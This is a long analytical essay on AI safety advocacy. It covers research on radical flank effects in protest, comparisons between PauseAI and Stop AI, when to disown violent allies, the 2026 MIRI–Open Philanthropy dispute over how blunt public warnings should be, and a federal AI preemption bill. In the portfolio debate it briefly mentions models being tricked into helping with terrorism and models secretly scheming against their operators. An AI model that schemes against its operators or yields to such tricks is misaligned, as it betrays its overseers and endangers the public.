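Radicals can make moderates look more reasonable by contrast, when people compare the two groups, or more extreme by association, when people see them as parts of the same thing.

Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, ran two online experiments to test whether radical groups do more to help or harm moderate ones. They asked 1,116 Americans about the animal rights movement and 1,656 about the climate movement. Participants in each experiment first read about a group whose demands and tactics varied independently, then all read the same description of a moderate group.

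In the climate experiment, this other group wanted either to phase out fossil fuels in cars and buildings over 15 years or to end all use of fossil fuels within a year. It either held peaceful marches and teach-ins or damaged fossil fuel companies' property and threw stones and bottles at their employees' cars. These were the average ratings of the moderate group:

| | Other group peaceful | Other group destructive |
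|---|---|---|
| Support, animal rights (7-point scale) | 5.01 | 5.25 |
| Support, climate (100-point scale) | 69.3 | 73.2 |
| Willingness to act for it, climate (100-point scale) | 48.9 | 53.1 |

The results favoured contrast, but the effects were small, with both increases in support about a seventh of a standard deviation. Radical demands, unlike radical tactics, made no reliable difference to support for the moderates. If the same is true of AI, Stop AI's call for a permanent ban does little to make PauseAI look moderate, but tactics such as its use of a padlock might help.

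In the animal rights experiment, destructive tactics cut support for the radical group that used them from 3.94 to 2.99, a drop about four times as large as the moderates' gain. The experiments compared a destructive group with a peaceful one, so they don't show whether moderates would be better off without a second group.

Simpson and colleagues note that their method encouraged people to contrast the two groups, because they read about both within minutes. They also warn that the benefit could shrink or even reverse if opponents persuade the public that the groups are closely linked. The experiments included no such attempt by opponents, but several people tried to link the groups in this way in April 2026.

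Social Change Lab, which studies protest, looked for the effect outside the laboratory. In November 2022 the British group Just Stop Oil spent a week blocking the M25, the motorway around London. YouGov surveyed the same 1,415 people before and after. *Radical tactics can increase support for more moderate groups* reports that people whose awareness of Just Stop Oil rose tended to increase their support for Friends of the Earth, a much more conventional environmental group (p = 0.007). Markus Ostarek and colleagues published the research in a journal in 2024.

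The proportion of people supporting Friends of the Earth rose from 50.3 to 52.9 per cent, but most of that increase probably had causes other than greater awareness of Just Stop Oil. Average awareness of Just Stop Oil rose by 0.21 points, and each extra point was associated with 0.09 points more support for Friends of the Earth. Awareness therefore seems to explain only about 0.02 of the 0.06-point rise in average support. A United Nations climate conference was also in the news during the protest and may have contributed. Greater awareness of Just Stop Oil was not associated with more support for climate policies. The relationship was slightly negative, though it could easily have been due to chance.

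In the largest experiment, extreme protests did not make a more moderate group more popular. The experiment, reported in *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement*, measured how 8,001 French adults reacted to a peaceful march, an office occupation, a transport blockade and damage to infrastructure. The extreme protests reduced support for the group responsible, willingness to join the climate movement and support for climate policies, with larger drops for more extreme protests.

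Two smaller studies, described in Anthropocene Magazine (2025), also found that extreme protest alienated people from the activists, but found no evidence that it reduced support for the wider climate movement. The studies involved 178 Australian students and 511 people in the United Kingdom, so they could easily have missed a modest effect.

Whether radical tactics help or harm moderates may depend on the audience. *Radical climate protests shaped portrayals of moderate activists and reader attitudes* (Mayrhofer, Fassnacht and colleagues, 2026) compares Fridays for Future, which mainly held authorised marches, with Last Generation, which blocked traffic and vandalised property. The researchers used a language model to classify 2,376 German news articles and 225,121 reader comments. In the month after coverage of Last Generation increased, articles became more favourable to Fridays for Future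 than the researchers would otherwise have expected. So did comments on left-leaning news sites, but comments on right-leaning sites became less favourable. Over longer periods, the benefits disappeared.

There is much stronger evidence that radical tactics make radicals unpopular than that they make moderates popular. A moderate group should not count on benefiting from radical tactics, and it has particular reason to worry if it needs support from people who already dislike the movement.

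### Whether the climate results apply to AI

Nobody seems to have run a similar experiment with AI protest groups. The closest recent study is *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026), a survey experiment with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. It found that making AI a political issue reduced its potential to mobilise people. This gives anyone planning a mass movement some reason for caution, but the experiment did not test whether one group's blockade helps or harms another.

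The climate groups are better known than the AI groups. After the M25 protest, 92 per cent of those surveyed said they had heard of Just Stop Oil, whereas PauseAI's biggest protest as of February 2026 drew about 300 people. Moderates benefit from the contrast with radicals only if people can tell the groups apart, and Stop AI and PauseAI have confusingly similar names. Someone who first hears of both in a report on a firebombing will probably associate them with each other.

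AI protests may be becoming more familiar. In October 2026 activists held a nationwide protest to demand a freeze on rapid AI development and better laws from Congress (KQED, *Freeze AI Now*, 2026). The public is also receptive to criticism of AI. In a March 2026 NBC News poll, 46 per cent of American voters viewed AI negatively and 26 per cent positively (Fortune, 2026). Campaigners therefore have less need to shock people into worrying than to persuade them that something can be done.

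AI has also been less partisan than climate change in the United States, and campaigners have good reason to keep it that way. *Advice for Activists from the History of Environmentalism*, published by AI Impacts, argues that environmentalism became partisan partly because its leaders allied with Democrats and neglected rising Republicans. They also backed badly designed measures, such as a 1993 energy tax, which gave opponents something to rally against. This is only one movement's history, and fossil fuel companies also did much to divide the parties. But if disruptive AI protests affected right-leaning Americans as Last Generation's protests affected right-leaning German commenters, they could make a bipartisan law harder to pass.

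The biggest gap in these studies is that they all measure public or media opinion. Much AI safety work depends on a few officials and company staff, who know more about the groups than a survey respondent does. They may find it easier to tell PauseAI from Stop AI, but they also have more reason to fear a Stop AI member turning up at their office.

### Access and pressure

Critics of protest think safety groups depend on the trust of people in power. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* quotes the policy writer Anton Leicht, who worries that a popular campaign exposes reasonable organisations to "association with perceived crackpot protesters". He also thinks a mass movement would promote crude or unworkable proposals. Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who now works on AI safety, fears that an alliance with broader anti-AI groups would be overwhelmed by passionate people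 who misunderstand the problem. He gives arguments over data centres' water use as an example.

This harm is hard to detect, because an official who stops returning calls rarely explains why. A policy institute might lose a meeting because of a protest it had nothing to do with, or because the official was busy. Leicht's worry is plausible, but to support it he would need examples of officials who refused to deal with a moderate group because of someone else's protest.

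Defenders of protest reply that working from the inside has achieved less than it seemed to. It helped to produce President Biden's executive order on AI, but President Trump rescinded the order. It also helped to put testing requirements into the European Union's AI Act, which the EU then moved to weaken and delay. Felix De Simone of PauseAI US says campaigners should learn from the climate movement not to trust industry or let it set the terms of debate. Public pressure could make such gains harder to reverse, because politicians would have to answer to voters.

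Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab gives the example of Insulate Britain, whose members blocked major roads to demand better home insulation. The public disliked the roadblocks and the group, and the group thought it had failed. But Social Change Lab credits it with drawing so much attention to insulation that more moderate groups won real changes in policy. Similarly, the sociologist Herbert Haines found that during the American civil rights movement, white donors gave more to moderate Black organisations as more radical ones emerged. He counted the organisation that Martin Luther King led as radical, which shows how much ideas of what is radical can change.

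Berglund, Davis and Finnerty (2026) found in *Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil's civil disobedience* that the group got far more press coverage than Greenpeace or Friends of the Earth between 2022 and 2025. It made new oil and gas licences a bigger political issue and did not turn the public against climate policy, but its effect on support for the climate movement was unclear. Newspapers wrote mostly about the disruption. Articles mentioning the group were classified under tennis almost as often as under climate change, because its members had interrupted Wimbledon. Five members received prison sentences of four to five years.

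Attention from protests gives negotiators leverage only if they can offer a deal that would reduce the pressure. A group seeking home insulation can accept a larger government grant. But Stop AI wants a permanent ban, so a lobbyist who asks for independent audits cannot promise that granting them will stop protesters from blocking OpenAI's doorway. The lobbyist's leverage would have to come from a larger public that had noticed the protests and would accept something short of a ban.

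Lawful protest with a specific demand currently looks more promising for AI safety than blockades. It can show politicians that voters care, which PauseAI says a briefing alone cannot do, and it gives opponents less to use against other AI safety groups. Blockades could still help if the public came to know the groups well and a moderate bill was ready to benefit from the attention, but neither condition was met when Stop AI padlocked OpenAI's door.

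### When to disown an ally

Groups should treat possible violence by an ally differently from conduct that merely embarrasses them. A group that learns an ally may be planning violence should tell the police and the likely victims at once, even if this damages the movement. By its own account, Stop AI did this when the suspect was one of its founders. Its warning did more to protect people than any later statement of regret could have.

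The radical flank effect should play no part in that decision. Simpson and colleagues suggest that moderate groups may benefit from "strategically deploying and calling attention to" radicals whose tactics differ from their own, but the radicals in their climate experiment threw stones at people's cars. A moderate group that welcomed the benefit of such an attack would encourage the next one, and a four-point gain in public support does not justify putting people in danger.

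A group can condemn violence without abandoning everyone who is frightened or angry. PauseAI argues that people with legitimate concerns are more likely to act alone if they have no peaceful way to express them. Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's leaders, likewise wants nonviolent protest to give people "something other than violence to do". They may be right, but Moreno-Gama had found both groups before he allegedly attacked Altman's home. Moderators need a plan for people who worry them that goes beyond a warning or a ban, and they need to keep records. After the attack, a PauseAI moderator began deleting Moreno-Gama's messages, as is usual when banning someone, but stopped on realising that investigators might need them.

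A group can also reasonably part with someone who has endorsed violence but not committed any. In 2025 the Center for AI Safety hired the podcaster John Sherman as its director of public engagement, but soon parted ways with him after it emerged that he had called burning down AI labs the "proper reaction" to the danger. An organisation is responsible for the people it chooses to speak for it, and this remark was much more serious than rudeness.

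When a protest merely embarrasses other safety groups, they have reason to be more restrained in criticising it. *Protesters Arrested After Storming OpenAI Lobbying Office* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that police arrested 13 students in August 2026 after they had occupied OpenAI's Washington office for two hours. A safety group lobbying Congress that week might have needed to say that it had played no part and did not break the law, but it would not have needed to call the students dangerous. That would have been unfair without evidence and would have drawn more attention to the protest.

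Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, went further and testified in Kaufmyn's defence. He argued that letting companies create such risks for private gain was more unreasonable than her protest. People can support a protester's reasons, or object to a harsh punishment, without recommending padlocking doors as a tactic.

Distancing is most useful when people have confused two groups or when one is claiming to speak for the other. PauseAI had good reason to explain that it was not Stop AI, and was fair to point out that it forbids illegal action. Groups should ideally publish such rules before anything goes wrong, since a policy that appears the day after an arrest looks like an excuse. Simpson and colleagues think a clear separation could also strengthen the contrast that helps moderates, particularly if the separation is about tactics.

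A moderate group should not denounce radicals in public while encouraging them in private. If this became public, officials would have reason to distrust everything else the group had told them, and opponents could truthfully say that the moderates and radicals had been working together.

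## Careful or blunt public warnings: the 2026 dispute over MIRI and Open Philanthropy

Groups that use only lawful methods still have to decide how alarming their public warnings should be. In spring 2026 this question set off an angry argument on X and LessWrong, mostly between people who think AI could kill everyone. Someone had asked Rob Bensinger, who works in communications at MIRI, what bad things effective altruists had done about AI risk. He thought the movement's overall effect was probably good, but put the chance at only about 55 per cent. He posted his complaints as his own views, not MIRI's.

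### Bensinger's charges

He accused Dario Amodei and what he called a cluster of "Open-Phil-ish people" of choosing their words for effect instead of reporting what they thought. He said they played down the danger to look credible and save their influence for a better moment. In his view, the public can make sense of a technology only if specialists blurt out their opinions, or at least have agendas simple enough to understand, such as making money.

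Bensinger also accused his targets of using "modest epistemology" selectively, when a conclusion was unwelcome. The community uses this term for distrusting one's own reasoning and deferring to other people's. According to Bensinger, if someone argued that a safety method would stop working on more capable systems, his targets would answer that arguments have a poor record in AI and that they would wait for data.

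Finally, Bensinger thought they put the burden of proof in the wrong place. By his account, anyone who doubted that companies could align superintelligence with human goals had to prove that they couldn't, while anyone who thought governments could agree to stop had to prove that they could. If someone puts the chance of success at 50 per cent in both cases, this rule implies that companies should carry on. Reversing the burden implies that they should stop, on the same evidence. Bensinger said no mature branch of engineering would let people go ahead merely because nobody could prove that the result would kill a lot of people.

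### Alexander's defence of the portfolio

Scott Alexander replied that these people had been open about the danger. Karnofsky had called the situation terrifying and said that if everyone thought as he did, "we would probably just pause AI development". Amodei had put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25 per cent, and wished the world had five to ten more years before AI matched human abilities. Neither had said that every strategy except a pause was hopeless, but Alexander thought that was because neither believed it. He also defended careful phrasing on practical grounds, saying that people often told him his writing had made them take AI risk seriously after MIRI had put them off.

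Alexander had no better plan than to try a portfolio of desperate strategies and hope that one worked, an approach that makes sense only if the strategies don't damage one another too much. He thought that most of the field was doing this admirably, and that MIRI and a few PauseAI people were trying to sabotage every strategy but their own. He would have liked to support the campaign for a pause, but feared that its leaders would use any help for "knifing other safety advocates".

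Alexander then imagined a world in which MIRI had got its way. Anthropic would not exist, and no safety-minded people would have joined AI companies. xAI, Meta and OpenAI would be racing one another with hardly any alignment research. No head of a leading company would be urging policymakers to take the danger seriously. Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, would not have large amounts of computing power, and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, would not have $50 billion for a secretive alignment project. In exchange, the world would have gained a couple of years, which Alexander thought pointless. He argued that the important thing is the time between people recognising the danger and the danger arriving, and that slower progress would delay both equally.

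That last step assumes that people take the danger seriously only as AI becomes more capable. Suppose, with invented dates, that officials take it seriously in 2028 and it arrives in 2030, but that it would have arrived in 2032 without Anthropic. If officials respond only to more capable AI, then without Anthropic they would take the danger seriously in 2030 and still have two years to prepare. If they also respond to briefings, books and campaigns, they might take it seriously in 2028 anyway and have four years.

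A commenter who briefs European policymakers gave some reason to expect the longer gap. By his rough estimate, 88 per cent of those he dealt with had never discussed the problem, another 10 per cent had mostly heard people dismiss it, and only 2 per cent had heard enough to form an opinion. He thought the number of people doing briefings mattered more than whether they were blunt or careful.

In his scenario, Alexander also assumes that the people who joined AI companies would have done nothing as useful elsewhere. Oliver Habryka thought that the 200 or more who went to Anthropic, or tried to influence OpenAI from inside, could instead have drafted treaties, prepared material for Congress and explained the danger to every kind of audience. Some of the benefits on Alexander's list are doubtful too. A commenter who generally sympathised with him said that, as far as they knew, Sutskever's company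 had published nothing about how it would advance alignment. Another pointed out that many alignment researchers had worked on WebGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, so safety staff may have sped up the race they were worried about.

One former supporter of the portfolio idea objected that solving an obvious safety problem can increase the danger. If a company won't release a model until it has fixed a visible fault, fixing that fault allows the company to release the model with any less visible problems still in place. Someone replied that few faults delay a release, since people can trick most models into helping with terrorism and companies release them anyway. On that view, work to stop models from secretly scheming against their operators is clearly valuable, because companies would probably release scheming models too. Whether faults delay releases may differ between companies, but a strategy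 can evidently harm the rest of a portfolio unintentionally.

### Whether MIRI helped to start the race

Alexander said that anyone attacking Open Philanthropy's caution should first admit that MIRI was "directly responsible for all of our current problems". By his account, MIRI had introduced DeepMind to its funders, drawn Sam Altman and Elon Musk into AI, and built up excitement about superintelligence in Silicon Valley. He argued that if MIRI had thought harder about publicity, it might have realised that investors would hear that AI would be immensely powerful and pay less attention to the warning that it would destroy the world.

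Bensinger called this a myth that people repeat because it is funny. He didn't think MIRI had sped up AI on balance, and said that fear of doing so had constrained everything he wrote in his 13 years there. Another commenter thought much of the early publicity, such as Nick Bostrom's bestselling book on superintelligence, had little to do with MIRI.

Neither side offered evidence that would settle the matter. Even if MIRI introduced DeepMind to an investor, this may have changed little, because DeepMind might have found the money elsewhere. Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, once wrote that OpenAI's launch had "trashed humanity's chances of survival", so by his standards even a small part in it would be serious. But MIRI's part has no bearing on whether Amodei and Open Philanthropy speak candidly. As Bensinger pointed out, someone could think MIRI terrible in every way and still agree with him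 about Anthropic.

### Who held which views

Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, wrote the longest reply. He thought both posts were badly confused about who believed what. Redwood gets much of its money from Coefficient Giving, although none of the people he defended still worked there.

Bensinger had grouped Anthropic's leaders with people at Open Philanthropy, but Shlegeris judged them separately. He agreed that Anthropic's leaders tended to dismiss arguments about dangers that had not yet appeared, and thought it "somewhat reasonable" to accuse the company of putting the burden of proof in the wrong place. He believed Amodei sincerely put the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 5 per cent, and considered this view indefensible. But the people who had worked on the subject at Open Philanthropy, including Karnofsky, Ajeya Cotra and Joe Carlsmith, generally thought the risk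 was higher and had spent years analysing future systems. Shlegeris had never felt pressure from them to play down his fears. He suspected Bensinger had spent less than 40 hours discussing these issues with them.

Habryka thought Shlegeris had defended the wrong people, because he read Bensinger as describing mainly Anthropic's leaders, along with Alexander Berger of Coefficient and the head of the Centre for Effective Altruism, who have much more authority over the movement today. He added that Karnofsky had said many of the things on Bensinger's list ten years earlier and Cotra had said some of them more recently.

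Another participant remembered nothing like this from Cotra and had a chatbot search her writings. The search found mostly caveats, such as a request that people not share a draft report widely. Habryka said he could look for better examples, but was only about 75 per cent confident that they existed in writing. His recollection gives Bensinger some support but does not establish what Cotra said.

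Both men then narrowed the criticisms in their original posts. Bensinger apologised for seeming to criticise everyone at Open Philanthropy and for conflating the views of present leaders with older habits in the movement. Alexander withdrew his claim that MIRI had a strategy of undermining effective altruists. He had seen several of its communications staff do so and had assumed they spoke for the organisation. He limited his complaint to PauseAI, Bensinger and, less certainly, Yudkowsky.

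### The charge of sabotage

Bensinger answered the charge of sabotage by asking, "How are we doing that, exactly?" He doubted that a researcher at Anthropic would stop work because of his posts, or that the company would lose its lead. He also argued that if criticising another group's strategy was sabotage, Amodei had done it too in his essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, which attacked what seemed to be MIRI's argument without naming MIRI and dismissed the prospect of an agreement with China.

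Shlegeris also rejected the charge, although he found much of the criticism from pause advocates foolish and counterproductive. He thought they criticised other people's work because they believed it was bad or that the people doing it were corrupt. He did not think they planned to force anyone to adopt their own strategy. A commenter who knew PauseAI's British branch well said it spent essentially no time thinking about other safety advocates, and that people were judging the movement by one combative account on X. On the other side, one participant reported constant pressure to adopt strategies that would have destroyed their ability to do anything, for almost no gain in safety.

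Another commenter used a bargaining game to explain why each side thought the other had stopped cooperating. Two players each name a percentage of a pie. If the figures add up to 100 or less, both get what they named, and otherwise both get nothing. A split of 50 and 50 is stable, but so is 35 and 65, because a player who then asks for more gets nothing and one who asks for less gets less. The rules don't determine which split is fair. Alexander might similarly see restraint in criticising Anthropic as ordinary cooperation, while Bensinger sees it as giving up most of what he cares about.

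Nobody in the exchange named a grant, a recruit or a law that another group had lost because of pause advocates. Until someone does, "opposition" is a more accurate word than "sabotage". The quarrel itself did harm, however. Alexander's post discouraged Habryka so much that he seriously considered giving up his work, though by July he was launching Lightcone Commons.

### What the record shows

In December 2025, Yudkowsky had already asked Open Philanthropy's defenders for evidence to refute criticisms he had been making of the funder in private (Yudkowsky, 2025, *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*). He believed that two mistaken views had controlled its grants and publicity before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022: that human-level AI was probably at least 30 years away, and that the chance of AI ruining everything was below 10 per cent. His examples were a 2020 forecast by Cotra,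 with a median date 30 years ahead, and a report by Carlsmith that put the risk at about 5 per cent.

Yudkowsky compared Open Philanthropy to a well-dressed expert on a sinking ship. While someone else shouts for the passengers to get to the lifeboats, the expert announces a 10 per cent chance that the ship will take on enough water to sink within the week. Yudkowsky said that evidence of dissent inside Open Philanthropy would not change his mind, because organisations often tolerate opinions that they never act on. He wanted to know whether people with shorter timelines or greater fears had controlled substantial amounts of money or publicity.

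Some people who knew Open Philanthropy replied to *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* on LessWrong. One estimated that most of its AI safety funding had targeted scenarios with shorter timelines and higher risk, since many staff thought they could do more about those. Another recalled that most people making grants because of AI risk had considered a takeover more likely than Carlsmith did. Karnofsky wrote in late 2022 that he had little sympathy for anyone who confidently put the odds of a takeover "under 10% or over 90%". That is less specific than the 50 per cent Alexander attributed to him, but it still implies a serious risk.

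Yudkowsky's accusation had also covered effective altruists in Oxford. On the Effective Altruism Forum, a reply to *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* gave the results of a 2017 exercise at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Eight people estimated the year by which human-level AI had a 50% chance of having arrived. Six chose 2035 or earlier, and the median estimate was 2034, only 17 years ahead.

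These replies weaken Yudkowsky's charge but give Bensinger's some support. If people privately expected AI sooner than Cotra forecast, and thought it more dangerous than Carlsmith estimated, outsiders who relied on their reports got too reassuring a picture. One person remembered a confidential talk in 2018 by about two people who worked closely with Open Philanthropy or advised it. The speakers took short timelines seriously but would not say so publicly, because they feared others would conclude that AI was important but not that it was dangerous. Alexander blamed MIRI for failing to take this same precaution.

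Open Philanthropy may not have been concealing anything when it published a report pointing towards faster progress two months after ChatGPT's release. An engineer who worked on the report said the basic model had existed since December 2021, and its author had spent the next year adding features, responding to feedback and checking the results. If Open Philanthropy published its internal reasons for the grants it made before ChatGPT, they would be better evidence than anyone's memory.

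Luke Muehlhauser is a difficult case for Bensinger because he worked at Open Philanthropy and has been blunt. He wrote that his own reasoning since 2010 had led him to think that if anyone builds superintelligence under anything close to current conditions, everyone will probably die or lose nearly all their power. After giving weight to other people's opinions, he was more agnostic and did not consistently think this outcome probable. He gave both judgements, so readers could see how much other people's opinions had changed his conclusion. He attributed his disagreement with Yudkowsky to how confident anyone can be about poorly understood technology, and said that people with Yudkowsky's view should argue for it "loudly and repeatedly".

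Amodei's record is more mixed. He gave his figure of 25 per cent when an interviewer asked for one on stage, and it covers more than misaligned AI. Alexander thinks Amodei sees a fairly high risk of something like permanent dictatorship, which would fit with Shlegeris's belief that Amodei puts the risk from misalignment below 5 per cent. But someone who heard only that things might go "really, really badly" could not have known whether he meant extinction, tyranny or something milder. Bensinger also quotes him telling lawmakers that long-term risks are hard to address because they are "abstract and distant", a statement that is hard to defend when it comes from someone who expects extremely powerful AI within a few years.

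### Whether tailoring a message is dishonest

Bensinger does not object to people choosing their words carefully, but he thinks Anthropic and Open Philanthropy have been "careful in exactly the wrong direction", worrying about sounding alarmist when they should have worried about sounding reassuring. He would judge Anthropic by the average of its statements, giving more weight to those it tries hardest to publicise.

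Suppose, with invented numbers, that Amodei warns of disaster in an interview promoted to 50,000 people, and Anthropic announces a new model to 5 million without mentioning any danger. Half of these statements contain a warning, but weighted by audience, only about 1 per cent do. Alexander's quotations therefore show that Amodei has not hidden his fears, but not that most of Anthropic's audience has heard them.

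Still, a product announcement that leaves out extinction doesn't necessarily mislead anyone about it. A better test of honesty is whether listeners end up believing something the speaker thinks is false. An adviser who worries about both stolen AI models and engineered viruses can discuss the first with a defence minister and the second with a health minister without deceiving either. But she would deceive them if she let them think these were her greatest fears when she expected AI to take over. The 2023 accusations of lying over company safety policies depended on much the same distinction.

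Bensinger quotes a useful suggestion from Ryan Greenblatt, another critic of Amodei's essay. Greenblatt wished Amodei had distinguished more clearly between what a reasonable government should do and what he expects to happen with so little political will. An advocate who does this can ask for a modest law without implying that it would be enough. Greenblatt also thought the essay wrongly implied that Anthropic could handle the danger if it had a small lead.

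Blunt warnings can mislead people too. An official who acts on a sincere but overconfident warning may choose as badly as one who acts on a reassuring one. Shlegeris thought some of MIRI's beliefs about the risk were mistaken and led it to make unpersuasive arguments and bad recommendations, but he did not fault it for saying openly that the risk was high.

### Criticising a loosely defined group

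Bensinger had already misread the philosopher Will MacAskill in an earlier dispute. MacAskill had reviewed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares. MacAskill called its policy proposal extremely unlikely to happen and potentially harmful, but also described the risk of an AI takeover as "enormously important". Bensinger concluded that MacAskill was broadly content with the way things were going and thought the leading companies were sensible.

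Shlegeris told him this was a misreading. As he understood it, MacAskill put the chance of a takeover at perhaps 5 per cent and thought the companies were reckless. Shlegeris had also asked AI models to compare Bensinger's summary with the review, and got the answer that the summary was inaccurate and unfair.

Bensinger conceded that he had been overconfident. He said he should have pointed out tensions in the review and asked MacAskill which side he took, instead of arguing against a guess. But he also blamed MacAskill's wording, since "enormously important" might be a polite way to describe a risk of 1 in 10,000. The phrase had conveyed very little if it could cover both that risk and one of 5 per cent, which is 500 times larger. The mistake is a reason to be wary of Bensinger's summaries of other people's views, but it also supports his complaint about careful language.

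An accusation against a "cluster" is even harder to check than one against a single reviewer. When Shlegeris objected that Open Philanthropy's former AI staff did not fit the description, Habryka could answer that Bensinger had mainly meant other people. A critic can prevent this by naming each person, giving a dated quotation from them and stating which charge it supports. If nobody fits more than one of the charges, the cluster may not exist.

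Bensinger said he had deliberately worded his targets' views to expose their flaws, because years of milder conversations had not produced a serious change of course. Habryka thought this was often legitimate. He said a better post would have warned readers about it, but he didn't think a warning was always necessary. Bensinger's post had no warning, and people spent much of the argument on whether anyone held the views he described and much less on where the burden of proof should lie.

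Yudkowsky's request was fairer, because he named his examples, said what would change his mind and invited replies before publishing a full critique. But he too had sometimes kept quiet when a blunt remark might have helped. In the LessWrong discussion, he said he had thought the title of *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario about rapid AI progress, would damage its authors' credibility in 2027. He had not told them because he did not expect that to make a difference. One of them replied that the team had interviewed him early in the project, was not attached to the title and would probably have changed it if he had complained.

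## A federal bill that divided safety groups: the FRONTIER Act

Criticism of a bill is most useful while the text can still change, and legislatures give critics several chances to offer it. In 2024 California considered SB 1047, which would have made developers of the most expensive AI models write safety plans, keep the ability to shut their models down, and hire outside auditors. Encode was one of its sponsors. In July, Anthropic asked for amendments instead of simply supporting or opposing the bill. It wanted the state to penalise companies mainly after poor safety practices had led to a catastrophe, and to drop a proposed new regulator. The bill's author, Scott Wiener, accepted many of the changes, and in August Anthropic said the benefits probably outweighed the costs, but that it was not certain. OpenAI opposed the bill. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September, objecting that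 it regulated models by their size and cost regardless of how people used them. Nobody knows whether a firmer endorsement from Anthropic would have prevented the veto.

California passed the milder SB 53 a year later, and New York and Illinois followed with similar laws. The debate then shifted to whether Congress should override these state laws. Such preemption can set a ceiling, which stops states from demanding more than the federal law does, or a floor, which displaces only weaker state laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) recounts the earlier attempts. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, and in December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court. Safety groups could easily oppose both the ban and the order because neither offered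 much safety in return.

### What the June draft offered

On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. Sponsors publish a discussion draft to get comments before they introduce a bill. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), the draft would require AI developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish plans for assessing and managing catastrophic risk. It defined catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in property damage. Twice a year, a licensed auditor would check whether each company was following its plan and whether the plan was good enough. Companies that broke the rules could be liable for up to $1 million a day.

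In exchange, for three years states could not enforce laws "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. They could still regulate how people used and deployed models. Trahan's office said the draft would "federalize" the safety laws in California, New York and Illinois. The draft would also displace a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data.

State attorneys general could help enforce the federal rules. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) argued that this kept the federal government from being "a single point of failure". That protection was limited, however, because the federal government could freeze a state's lawsuit at any time by filing its own, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026).

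### A good framework at a high price

Anton Leicht, who had warned that moderate groups could lose their access to officials because of protests, thought it vital to build up the federal government's ability to regulate AI. Charlie Bullock, a senior research fellow at the Institute for Law & AI, took up that argument in *Congress Should Do Something* (2026). He argued that AI may create serious national security risks within ten years, and possibly within two. If it does, he wrote, the federal government will have to deal with them, because states lack the money, staff and constitutional authority. Bullock thought the government could not build the necessary expertise in a few months, so it should start now, even if the first rules are modest.

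This argument became more persuasive on 12 June, when the Trump administration used export controls to forbid Anthropic to give foreign nationals access to its Fable 5 model. In practice, this forced the company to withdraw the model from the public. Bullock complained that officials had improvised the decision under laws written for other purposes, without giving the company any due process. He did not say whether the decision was wise, but he expected more like it if Congress did nothing.

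Bullock also thought the draft would make companies disclose more than state laws did. Elon Musk's company xAI complies with California's law by publishing a safety plan that describes its practices cursorily, and California has no realistic way to demand a better one. Under the draft, the Commerce Department could set minimum standards. Audits can also be weak, because auditors have a reason to compete by being lenient if companies choose and pay them. Illinois requires audits, but its law doesn't explicitly empower any agency to write detailed rules for them. The draft would let a federal agency set conflict-of-interest rules and revoke an auditor's licence.

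For these reasons Bullock called the draft the best federal framework yet for the most advanced AI, but he thought its preemption clause would make it do more harm than good as written. No existing preemption law used the phrase "specifically regulating", so nobody could be sure how courts would read it. Bullock expected them to look at a state law's practical effect rather than its wording. In *National Meat Association v. Harris*, for example, the Supreme Court treated California's ban on selling certain pork as an attempt to give orders to slaughterhouses, which federal law did not allow.

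A state might forbid chatbot operators to let their products encourage children to harm themselves. On paper, this law would regulate deployment, but if a company could comply only by retraining its model, a court might decide that the law really regulates development and strike it down. Bullock was unsure whether state laws on children's chatbots would survive. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *How the Great American AI Act Harms Workers, Children, and Civil Rights* (2026) similarly argued that the division between development and deployment "breaks down under scrutiny" because developers do the core safety work before anyone deploys a model.

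Bullock was more worried about laws that states had not yet passed. He expected AI's dangers to become harder to deny between 2027 and 2029, which would let states pass measures that were politically unrealistic in 2026. The draft would block those that regulated development, and Congress might never replace its own rules. He would consider the draft a very reasonable compromise if it displaced only state laws on catastrophic risk, in return for federal rules on the same subject. He expected most of the AI safety community to support such a version or stay neutral.

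*A Missing Word Makes a Big Difference*, a reply to Bullock, disputed his reading of the clause. It complained that preemption had become a litmus test, and that people could hardly make a deal while they disagreed about what the deal was. Accounts of the draft did conflict. The Washington Examiner reported that it would leave Illinois's safety law alone, although Trahan's office had listed that law among those the draft would federalise.

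### The opposition

Several groups began campaigning before they could read the draft. In May, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), Encode, Demand Progress, Public Citizen and two others started a petition asking Trahan not to co-sponsor a ban on state AI laws. In *Voters Warn Trahan*, Billen said on Encode's behalf that such a ban would undo protections that Massachusetts lawmakers had worked hard to win. ARI then bought advertisements in Trahan's district, announcing them on the Monday of the week the draft appeared. According to MacKenzie's *ARI Launches Massachusetts Ad Campaign Urging Rep. Trahan to Oppose Preemption*, the advertisements told her constituents to call her and sign a petition against the ban.

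The campaigners' decision to start early was defensible, because Trahan had publicly said she was working on a bill that would displace state laws, and legislators are easier to talk out of a clause before they have committed to it. But the campaigners didn't yet know what the public would get in exchange, so they couldn't fully judge the deal.

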